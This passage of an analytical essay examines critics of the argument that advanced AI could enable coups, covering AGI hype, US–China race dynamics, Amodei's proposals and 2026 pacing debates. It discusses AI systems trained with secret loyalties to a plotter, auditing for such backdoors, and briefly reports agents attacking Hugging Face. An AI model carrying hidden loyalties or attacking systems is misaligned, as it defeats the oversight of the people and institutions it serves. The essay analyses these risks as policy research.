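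In 2025 the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of the technology industry, described AGI as "the argument to end all other arguments". Its example is Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. When people objected to the effect of data centres on the climate, he replied that humans were not organised well enough to solve climate change, so the best hope was to build more AI. The institute says that people who sold earlier technical fixes at least had to explain how they would work, whereas people who promise AGI can leave the explanation to the AGI. It adds that such talk makes programmers authorities on medicine or education and leaves nurses and teachers with little say.

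The institute also cites the Strategic Computing Initiative, on which the Reagan administration spent a billion dollars in the 1980s to bring about general advances in AI and new military abilities. Fear that Japan would dominate AI helped to get the money approved. The programme failed even by its own standards. Its failure is a good reason to be careful with promises of machine armies, but the state of computing in the 1980s is weak evidence of how far AI will get by 2035.

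The institute does not discuss coups in its argument about AGI, but it says in passing that if companies achieved AGI, power would become still more concentrated in the few that already control the computing and data. This is very close to the concentration premise, so the institute and Davidson and colleagues disagree mostly about whether such AI is coming. The institute cites a survey of nearly 500 AI researchers, 76% of whom thought that scaling up existing methods was unlikely to produce AGI. The survey came out in March 2025, before the hacking and persuasion results of 2026. It also concerns AGI, and a plotter could stage a coup with much less capable AI.

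In his Noema essay *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan examines how people come to see a future as inevitable. Since the middle of the twentieth century, he writes, forecasters have kept promising human-level AI in a couple of decades. He thinks this timeline suits companies because it is near enough to justify enormous investment and far enough away to put off any reckoning. The investment then draws researchers away from other kinds of AI. If human-level AI does arrive, people will say the forecasters were right, though the investment their forecasts attracted will have helped bring it about.

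O'Sullivan also traces how the idea spread from Cold War strategists to internet forums and then to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible by careful calculation and has put a lot of money into AI safety. The coup argument shares some of this history. William MacAskill, who helped found both effective altruism and 80,000 Hours, works at Forethought. This connection helps explain why the argument appeared where it did and found readers quickly, but it doesn't affect whether a general could rely on robots to carry out a coup.

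O'Sullivan does not write about coups either, but one of his examples is relevant to them. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, over doubts about his candour. Most of the staff threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and within days Altman was back and most of the board had gone. O'Sullivan tells the story to show that profit matters more at OpenAI than saving humanity. It also shows that the people with formal authority over an AI company may be unable to use that authority against a popular chief executive, even if he is planning a coup.

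### A coup in which AI is the excuse

Of the four critics, only Salvaggio (2025) writes about a coup, in *Anatomy of an AI Coup*. His essay appeared on 9 February 2025, two months before the Forethought report, so it is not a reply to that report. He thought the Department of Government Efficiency was already carrying out a coup from inside federal offices, without soldiers or martial law.

In Salvaggio's account, the AI only has to seem like a plausible substitute for civil servants long enough for someone to get rid of them. Their knowledge goes with them, and whoever writes the chatbot's instructions then decides what the office does. If the system breaks down, its makers benefit again, because only they can repair it. Salvaggio calls AI "a technology for manufacturing excuses". People then argue about how well the software will replace an office instead of whether to close it, so the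 question goes to engineers instead of Congress.

Salvaggio's account is the opposite of determinism, since people make every decision and use AI as cover. It also challenges the coup argument more seriously than anything Mueller or O'Sullivan says. If Salvaggio is right, a leader can remove the officials who might refuse an order without waiting for the far more advanced AI that Davidson and colleagues have in mind, and anyone watching only for superhuman AI would miss the danger.

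His predictions have had mixed results. He said the first sign of a completed coup would be an automated system taking over Congress's spending decisions. That had not happened by the time the department closed in 2026, though a great many officials had left by then.

A leader can use an excuse to dismiss an office's staff, but not to do their work or to surround a parliament. Salvaggio's coup might well come before the one that Davidson and colleagues describe, with the same leader in charge of both.

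Salvaggio cites Winner's account of the atomic bomb and suggests that if people merely believe a technology is as dangerous as the bomb, they may accept the same rigid control over it. He thinks years of talk about existential risk have persuaded legislators that only a technical elite can manage AI. Warnings about coups could strengthen that belief, although a careful reader would not conclude from the story of Dr. Reeves that one technical expert should be in charge.

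### False, distracting or convenient

These critics say that the forecast of very powerful AI is false, that it distracts people from present harms, and that it benefits the people who make the forecast. They often don't distinguish these claims, but only the first, if true, would undermine a premise of the coup argument.

Knowing who benefits from a forecast cannot settle whether it is true. Arms manufacturers stood to gain from two American warnings, only one of which was correct. In the 1960 presidential campaign, John F. Kennedy said the Soviet Union was ahead in long-range missiles, but by the end of 1961 American intelligence had found that the Soviets had only a handful. In early 2022, American officials warned that Russia was about to invade Ukraine, and it did.

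A person's claim is weaker evidence when they would benefit from making it whether or not it was true. Suppose that AI companies would predict powerful AI with a probability of 90% if it were really coming and 80% if it were not, because the prediction attracts investors either way. Someone who thought the chance was 20% before hearing the prediction should then raise it only to about 22%, but would have no reason to lower it. Stronger evidence would have to come from sources that do not rely on the companies' word, such as tests by outside bodies.

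It is also unclear whether AI companies benefit from the coup argument. Davidson and colleagues name AI company executives as possible usurpers and call for outsiders to audit the companies' models, which would be an odd way to promote them. But the argument also makes AI products sound powerful, and a company can use it to present itself as more trustworthy than its rivals.

The charge of distraction is partly an empirical claim, and the evidence for it is mixed. O'Sullivan fairly describes President Biden's executive order on AI as mentioning civil rights and labour but putting its firmest duties on the developers of the largest future models. But President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, including the parts about civil rights and the parts about future models. In that case, people who wanted less regulation of any kind prevailed over both concerns. Oldenburg and Papyshev, who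 think that such narratives do narrow policy, concede that they cannot say how the ideas reach policymakers.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Hoes and Gilardi tested whether warnings of AI catastrophe distract the public from present harms. In three experiments with about 10,800 people, reading about AI catastrophe made participants more worried about it, but no less worried about bias, misinformation and other present problems. The experiments did not test whether a legislature can act on both kinds of problem at once. Researchers also have limited time, and Blili-Hamelin, Graziul, Salvaggio and colleagues argue in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) that the focus on AGI makes it harder for the field to choose good goals.

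If the charge is right, people have their priorities wrong, but the danger they worry about could still be real. The conflict between priorities is also smaller for coups than for extinction. O'Sullivan wants public ownership of some computing, limits on surveillance, and proof that AI is safe before anyone deploys it, and he says none of this depends on whether AGI arrives. All three would also hinder someone plotting a coup. Other measures against coups do compete for time with work on present harms. For example, auditing AI for hidden loyalties does not help a warehouse worker whose movements an algorithm dictates.

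A legislator choosing between those two needs to know roughly how likely a coup is. A committee with time for one bill might reasonably choose the one on warehouse workers if the risk over thirty years were 3%, and the one on robot armies if it were 26%, which are the low and high figures in the earlier illustration. Calling the coup argument a distraction therefore depends on a forecast, even though O'Sullivan's proposals may not.

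## The charge that coup warnings feed a national AI race

Some critics worry more about how governments will react to warnings of AI-backed tyranny than about whether the warnings are true. A government that believes AI could give a few people lasting power over everyone else may try to build that AI before its rivals do and leave the safeguards for later. Warning about coups would then speed up the development of AI that could enable them.

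The charge combines three claims: that people have used fear of AI-backed tyranny to argue for a race with China, that the coup argument implies America should race, and that racing would make a coup in America more likely. The third claim counts against the second, because it gives anyone who fears a coup in America a reason not to race.

### Tyranny abroad and tyranny at home

Dario Amodei of Anthropic is the critics' main target. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he compares powerful AI to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and asks who might use it to seize or keep power. He accepts that AI could replace human helpers and would lack the conscience that can restrain them. He lists the possible abusers in order of severity: the Chinese Communist Party, democracies that are strong in AI, undemocratic countries that host large data centres, and AI companies, including his own.

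Davidson and colleagues worry most about company executives, heads of state and military officials. Amodei's list differs partly because it includes repression by governments already in power and conquest of one country by another, both of which China's rulers could carry out without staging a coup.

Amodei wants America to stop selling China advanced chips, the machines that make them, and data centres. He also wants democracies to give AI to their armies and intelligence services, and to use it for defence in every way "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". He would forbid mass surveillance and mass propaganda at home, and he suggests that branches of government other than the executive may need to oversee the most powerful military systems. AI companies could publicly promise not to stockpile military hardware or let one person use huge amounts of computing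 power without accountability. Companies that kept those promises could not secretly build a private army, and their executives would find it harder to keep the best AI for themselves.

A measure against one of these dangers can do nothing about the other, or make it worse:

| Measure | Effect on the danger from a foreign autocracy | Effect on the danger of a coup at home |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing to sell advanced chips to China | Slows the rival | Does not stop a plotter; may leave no foreign power able to resist him later |
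| Giving the best AI to the country's own army | Strengthens its defence | Gives a plotter more machines to take over |
| Merging AI companies into one national project | May protect secrets | Puts the best AI under one chain of command |
| Auditing AI for hidden loyalties | May expose foreign sabotage | May expose a plot by an executive |
| Limiting surveillance of citizens | Little effect | Makes opponents harder to find |

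A large American lead over China would make it harder for other countries to stop someone who had seized power in Washington from making his rule permanent. Amodei acknowledges that some of the dangers he describes are in tension with one another, but he does not discuss this case.

### Selling a race to Washington

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how companies have used China in their lobbying. In 2017 the Chinese government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. That year, according to a *New Yorker* report that Transformer cites, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government funding to keep up. One official later decided that this was just a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned a Senate hearing on Facebook's handling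 of personal data that restricting innovation in fields such as facial recognition would leave America behind its Chinese competitors.

Opponents later used the same warning against a Californian bill that would have made companies test powerful models for safety before releasing them. A website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz said the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". In 2025 OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its advice to the Trump administration, and linked it to requests for new data centres and looser copyright rules. OpenAI contrasted American AI "built on democratic principles" with the authoritarian AI it expected from the Chinese Communist Party.

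So the first claim is true of foreign tyranny. But none of Transformer's examples involves a warning about a coup in America, and several predate the Forethought report by years. Lobbyists also have little need for a report on coups, because they already use the goal of beating China to support opposite policies. Anthropic argues that America can stay ahead by keeping chips from China, while the chipmaker Nvidia argues that America wins by sharing its technology with the world.

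Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who worked with Transformer's writer on the lobbying history, argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that China is not in the race many Americans describe. On their account, whoever first builds AI far beyond human ability gains lasting dominance. Transformer's evidence partly supports him. China's main plan for AI, the AI+ Initiative, aims to spread applications through industry and does not mention AGI. The country's latest five-year plan says only that it will "explore development paths" towards AGI. The government has not pooled the country's computing power in one place, as a serious state programme to build AGI would require. Zhipu, a leading Chinese developer, had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI.

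A published plan is weak evidence of what an army is doing in secret, though, and the heads of several Chinese AI companies say they want to build AGI. China could also change course, especially if its leaders read American documents such as the government's AI plan of July 2025, whose first line declares a race for "global dominance". According to Transformer, a Chinese participant at a conference in Shanghai complained that the declaration made it very hard for people in China to argue for safeguards. Ó hÉigeartaigh worries most that a false belief in a race could start a real one.

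### What racers and coup theorists both believe

The coup argument lends some support to the case for racing. Someone who accepts that a few months' lead in AI could let a small group defeat a whole state has good reason to think one country could use a similar lead to defeat another. Davidson and colleagues even borrow Amodei's phrase "country of geniuses".

But the case for racing also assumes that the rival would use its lead against other countries, and that America's lead would stay in the hands of people who can be trusted with it. The coup argument gives a reason to doubt the second assumption, because a president or an executive who seized power would also take over the country's lead in AI. Amodei ranks countries by their current kind of government, which a coup would change.

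*AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination*, an article in the left-wing American magazine Current Affairs, attacks the assumption about rivals. It replies to Amodei's January essay and is not about coups. It points out that autocracy concerns how a country treats its own people, while aggression concerns how it treats others. Amodei himself says that the Chinese people would be the most likely victims of their government's AI. The article argues that America's record of aggression this century is much worse than China's, citing among other examples the American capture of Venezuela's president in January 2026.

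The distinction is sound, and Amodei's essay needs more evidence than China's surveillance of its own citizens to show that China would attack anyone else. Current Affairs is less convincing when it calls China a far more trustworthy power. China has not fought a war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979, but it refuses to rule out force against Taiwan, and its soldiers fought a deadly clash with Indian troops in 2020. Past restraint is also weak evidence of how any government, including one that had just come to power in an American coup, would behave if AI made conquest easy.

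If Current Affairs is right about America's record, its readers should worry more than Amodei does about a coup in the United States. Whoever seized power would command an army that has often fought abroad, and neither Congress nor elections would restrain them.

Current Affairs also complains that Amodei ignores the security dilemma, in which one state's defensive measures look threatening to other states, which arm in response and leave everyone less safe. AI makes the problem worse because the same skills can be used for both attack and defence. When Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to American companies to repair their software, officials in Beijing had reason to see it as a hacking tool that only the other side had. Current Affairs compares Amodei's proposed "entente" of democracies to the alliances that turned a local crisis into a world war in 1914.

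### The case for staying ahead

Amodei's best reply is that countries could defend themselves with drones and cyberdefence only if their AI were about as good as the attacker's, and a lead in AI could grow quickly. If each generation of AI helps to build the next, the leading country may pull so far ahead that no other can catch it. Countries that had waited to find out whether it was aggressive would then be unable to defend themselves.

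Nuclear weapons might still deter an attack, but Amodei is not confident that they would. AI might find the submarines that carry them or disable the satellites that detect a launch. A country might also fall gradually to surveillance and propaganda, without any moment when a nuclear threat would make sense. He admits that these things may not be feasible, but thinks the stakes are too high to rely on that. Even a balance of power would not satisfy him, because each power could use AI to repress its own population, as in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*.

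He also denies that keeping China behind means racing. In an interview with ChinaTalk, a publication on China and technology, he said he was still worried about a race, especially a close one, because both countries would then have every reason to keep pushing. If testing a new system properly for hidden loyalties takes six months, a country twelve months ahead can do the tests and still lead by six, but a country two months ahead would finish them four months behind, and its leaders would be tempted to skip them. Export controls could therefore allow time for the audits that Davidson and colleagues want.

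This argument is strong and does not depend on China's plans mentioning AGI, but it works only if the leading country uses its lead to be cautious. A government that has heard for years that it must win is unlikely to use a comfortable lead to stop and run tests. The blogger Zvi, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, supports the export controls but objects to Amodei's adversarial framing and thinks Amodei's essay encourages racing.

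Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees with Amodei that America cannot simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei has asserted the danger of a Chinese lead more than demonstrated it. Bauschard asks which abilities the lead would cover, how long it would last, and how a slightly better model would bring military domination when factories, energy and alliances also matter. The same questions apply to someone plotting a coup at home, but his task is easier than a foreign conqueror's because he may already command part of the army and only needs the rest not to intervene.

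### Fear of somebody else's coup

A warning about coups could also start a race inside a country. When Davidson posted a summary of the report online, one reader imagined a cynical leader responding by putting his allies in charge of the AI companies and acting against people he disliked, so that anyone who seized power would be on his side. The leader might also speed up the race with China. The reader offered this as something to think about, without endorsing it.

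Another participant answered that the strategy is unlikely to succeed. Only one person or a small group can win such a contest, and allies often turn on each other, so nearly everyone would do better to help the others prevent any coup. The first reader agreed, but doubted that leaders would see this. During the Cold War, America and the Soviet Union kept installing and supporting dictators whose loyalty was doubtful.

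Davidson and colleagues rely on much the same hope as the second participant. They argue that even powerful people have good reason to support strong safeguards as long as nobody knows who would come out on top. That is persuasive for a senator or the head of the fourth-largest AI company, but less so for a president who already commands the army and so would probably expect to win.

Turkey shows how a leader can use the fear of a coup to gain power. After the 2016 coup attempt, President Erdoğan's government dismissed more than 100,000 public employees by emergency decree, and the next year voters narrowly approved constitutional amendments that greatly strengthened the presidency. An actual coup attempt gave Erdoğan much better grounds for emergency powers than a research report would. But a president who wanted to remove the head of an AI company could accurately quote Davidson and colleagues,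 who name such people as possible usurpers. In a fictional story they tell, a character named Dr. Reeves gives his AI systems a secret loyalty because he fears what the Pentagon will do.

The remedy for this misuse of coup warnings is to check who gains power from each precaution. A president who truly feared a coup by an AI executive could send auditors who also report to Congress and the courts. If the auditors report only to him, the precaution shifts the danger of a coup from the company to his own office.

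### How winning could endanger democracy

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman make the fullest argument that racing raises the risk of a coup at home, in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024). They start from the racers' own assumption that superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) would give a state a decisive military advantage. AI that could overpower a foreign army, they argue, could also overpower courts, legislatures and citizens, and whoever controlled it would no longer need their cooperation. A state that raced to protect its democracy might therefore destroy that democracy by winning the race. They add that racing would raise the risk that people lose control of the AI, and the risk of war, because a rival facing permanent defeat might attack first.

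They conclude that the two powers face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to hold back if it believes the other will too. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each does better by racing no matter what the other does. An invented example shows how a coup risk can turn one into the other. The numbers are the value of each outcome to American citizens.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
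| America holds back | 4 | 0 |
| America races | 5 | 1 |

Here racing is better for Americans whatever China does. Suppose, though, that if America wins the race alone, there is a 40% chance that somebody uses the winning AI to seize the country, which leaves citizens with nothing. Their payoff from winning alone then falls from 5 to 3, and they do better to hold back if they think China is more than 50% likely to hold back too. A coup risk of 10% would lower the payoff only to 4.5, and racing would still be better whatever China did. In this example, holding back can be better only if the coup risk exceeds 20% and Americans think China is likely enough to hold back too.

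Katzke and Futerman assume that states act rationally to survive, but the interests of the ruler who decides whether to race can differ from those of the state. A president who expects to be the one who seizes the country would subtract nothing from the 5 in the table, and might add to it.

Their argument also depends on the loyalty premise. A robot army could defeat a foreign enemy and still refuse an order to storm parliament, if its developers had trained it well and tested the result. Racing does not make that impossible, but it takes away the time for testing and gives commanders an excuse to leave hard cases unsettled. In the Forethought report, for example, robots must obey both the law and the head of state, with no rule for which comes first when they conflict.

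Secrecy is another drawback. Leicht, in *Locked Down*, describes American officials limiting access to the best models to trusted partners and moving control of AI policy from technology entrepreneurs to the intelligence agencies. He attributes this to companies and officials reacting to real dangers, not to bad intent, but he thinks that blind trust in the shift would lead to a "self-entrenching power concentration". He expects governments to take control in some form because the security risks are real, and wants them to choose measures that distribute some of the power. Davidson and colleagues, starting from the risk of a coup, similarly warn governments against centralising AI development unnecessarily.

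Davidson has also said outright that the argument could support slowing down. When he posted the summary, he suggested that if the fear of losing control of AI does not persuade people to slow it, the danger of coups might, and that this would achieve many of the same goals. It is hard to accuse people who want a slowdown of trying to start a race, though a suspicious reader may take this as a sign that they are using the coup argument to get a slowdown they wanted anyway.

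### Pacing, and who sets the pace

The debate changed in September 2026, when Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for the industry to slow down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He proposed that companies take longer to make each model safe, without stopping training altogether, and thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

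His plan has three parts. First, every leading company would let outside evaluators work inside it with employee-like access, much as bank supervisors sometimes do. Anthropic committed to this immediately. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult. Third, democratic governments would then try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

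Amodei was writing about AI that escapes control, but the evaluators could also help against coups. They would see the training itself, so they would have a much better chance than ordinary auditors of finding a hidden loyalty. Finding one would help only if they could report it, and Anthropic's cuts to METR's report that autumn show why that condition matters.

The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that the Anthropic co-founder argued a slowdown must not let China overtake America and its allies. He still backed limits on chips and stronger protection against the theft and copying of models. Falcucci, in *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, a letter to Singapore's *Straits Times*, doubted that China would hold talks with people who call it a "grave danger". He cited a study in which hostile descriptions of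 an adversary made the public less willing to cooperate against a common threat, though he conceded that the study did not cover political leaders. Falcucci would rather talk about what both countries could lose.

Other critics asked who would be in charge. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that commercial competition encourages recklessness, but objected to letting the industry regulate itself, and noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public. For someone worried about coups, a further drawback is that an agreement among a few companies could preserve the leading company's advantage and give a handful of executives a reason to meet privately about the world's most powerful systems.

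Giving the job to the government only moves the risk. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that Amodei had called in June for a government agency that could block or withdraw dangerous models, like the one that certifies aircraft. Such an agency might stop an executive from releasing a secretly loyal system, but a president who controlled it could use it to shut down every AI company except a friendly one. The Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic earlier that year suggests this worry is more than theoretical, so it would matter a great deal whether courts could overrule the agency quickly.

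Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind all expressed support for Amodei's proposal. President Trump refused because, he said, "whoever wins AI wins". Leavy (2026) agreed with Trump in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. On 29 September, Trump and six technology companies signed an accord under which the companies would adopt internal controls and bring in outside auditors, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

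This episode is the best evidence so far on whether warnings feed the race. Amodei, the most prominent person to warn of AI-backed tyranny, asked for a slower pace, and the president turned him down by appealing to victory over rivals. Neither the president nor Leavy needed the fear of a coup to make that case. But Amodei had spent years telling Washington that China must not get ahead, so his opponents could now use a version of his argument against him.

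### Talks with Beijing

China reacted roughly as the security dilemma would predict. Alberto quotes the *Global Times*, a state newspaper, which called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and keep American control of the most advanced systems. Amodei's chip controls may both make caution feasible, as he says, and make the American lead permanent, as it looks from Beijing.

The American and Chinese governments began talking anyway. Earlier in the year, Transformer mentioned a report that they were considering official discussions on AI, with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leading the American side. On 25 September, after Trump met Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November. In its statement the next day, China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".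 Years of talk about a race had evidently not made cooperation impossible, though agreeing to report incidents is a much smaller commitment than agreeing to limit what each side may build.

Such a channel between Washington and Beijing could still be useful during a coup. If robots surrounded the White House, Chinese commanders would not know whether they were watching a domestic crisis or the start of a war, and being able to call someone in Washington might keep them from having to guess. The channel would help less if the president and the coup leader both used it and each claimed to speak for the United States.

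A later agreement to slow down would reduce the pressure to deploy untested military AI. It would probably not settle whom the AI obeys, because neither government is likely to let the other inspect how its weapons are trained. American auditors, courts and legislators would have to use whatever extra time the agreement gave them to check whether their country's military AI was secretly loyal to an American plotter.
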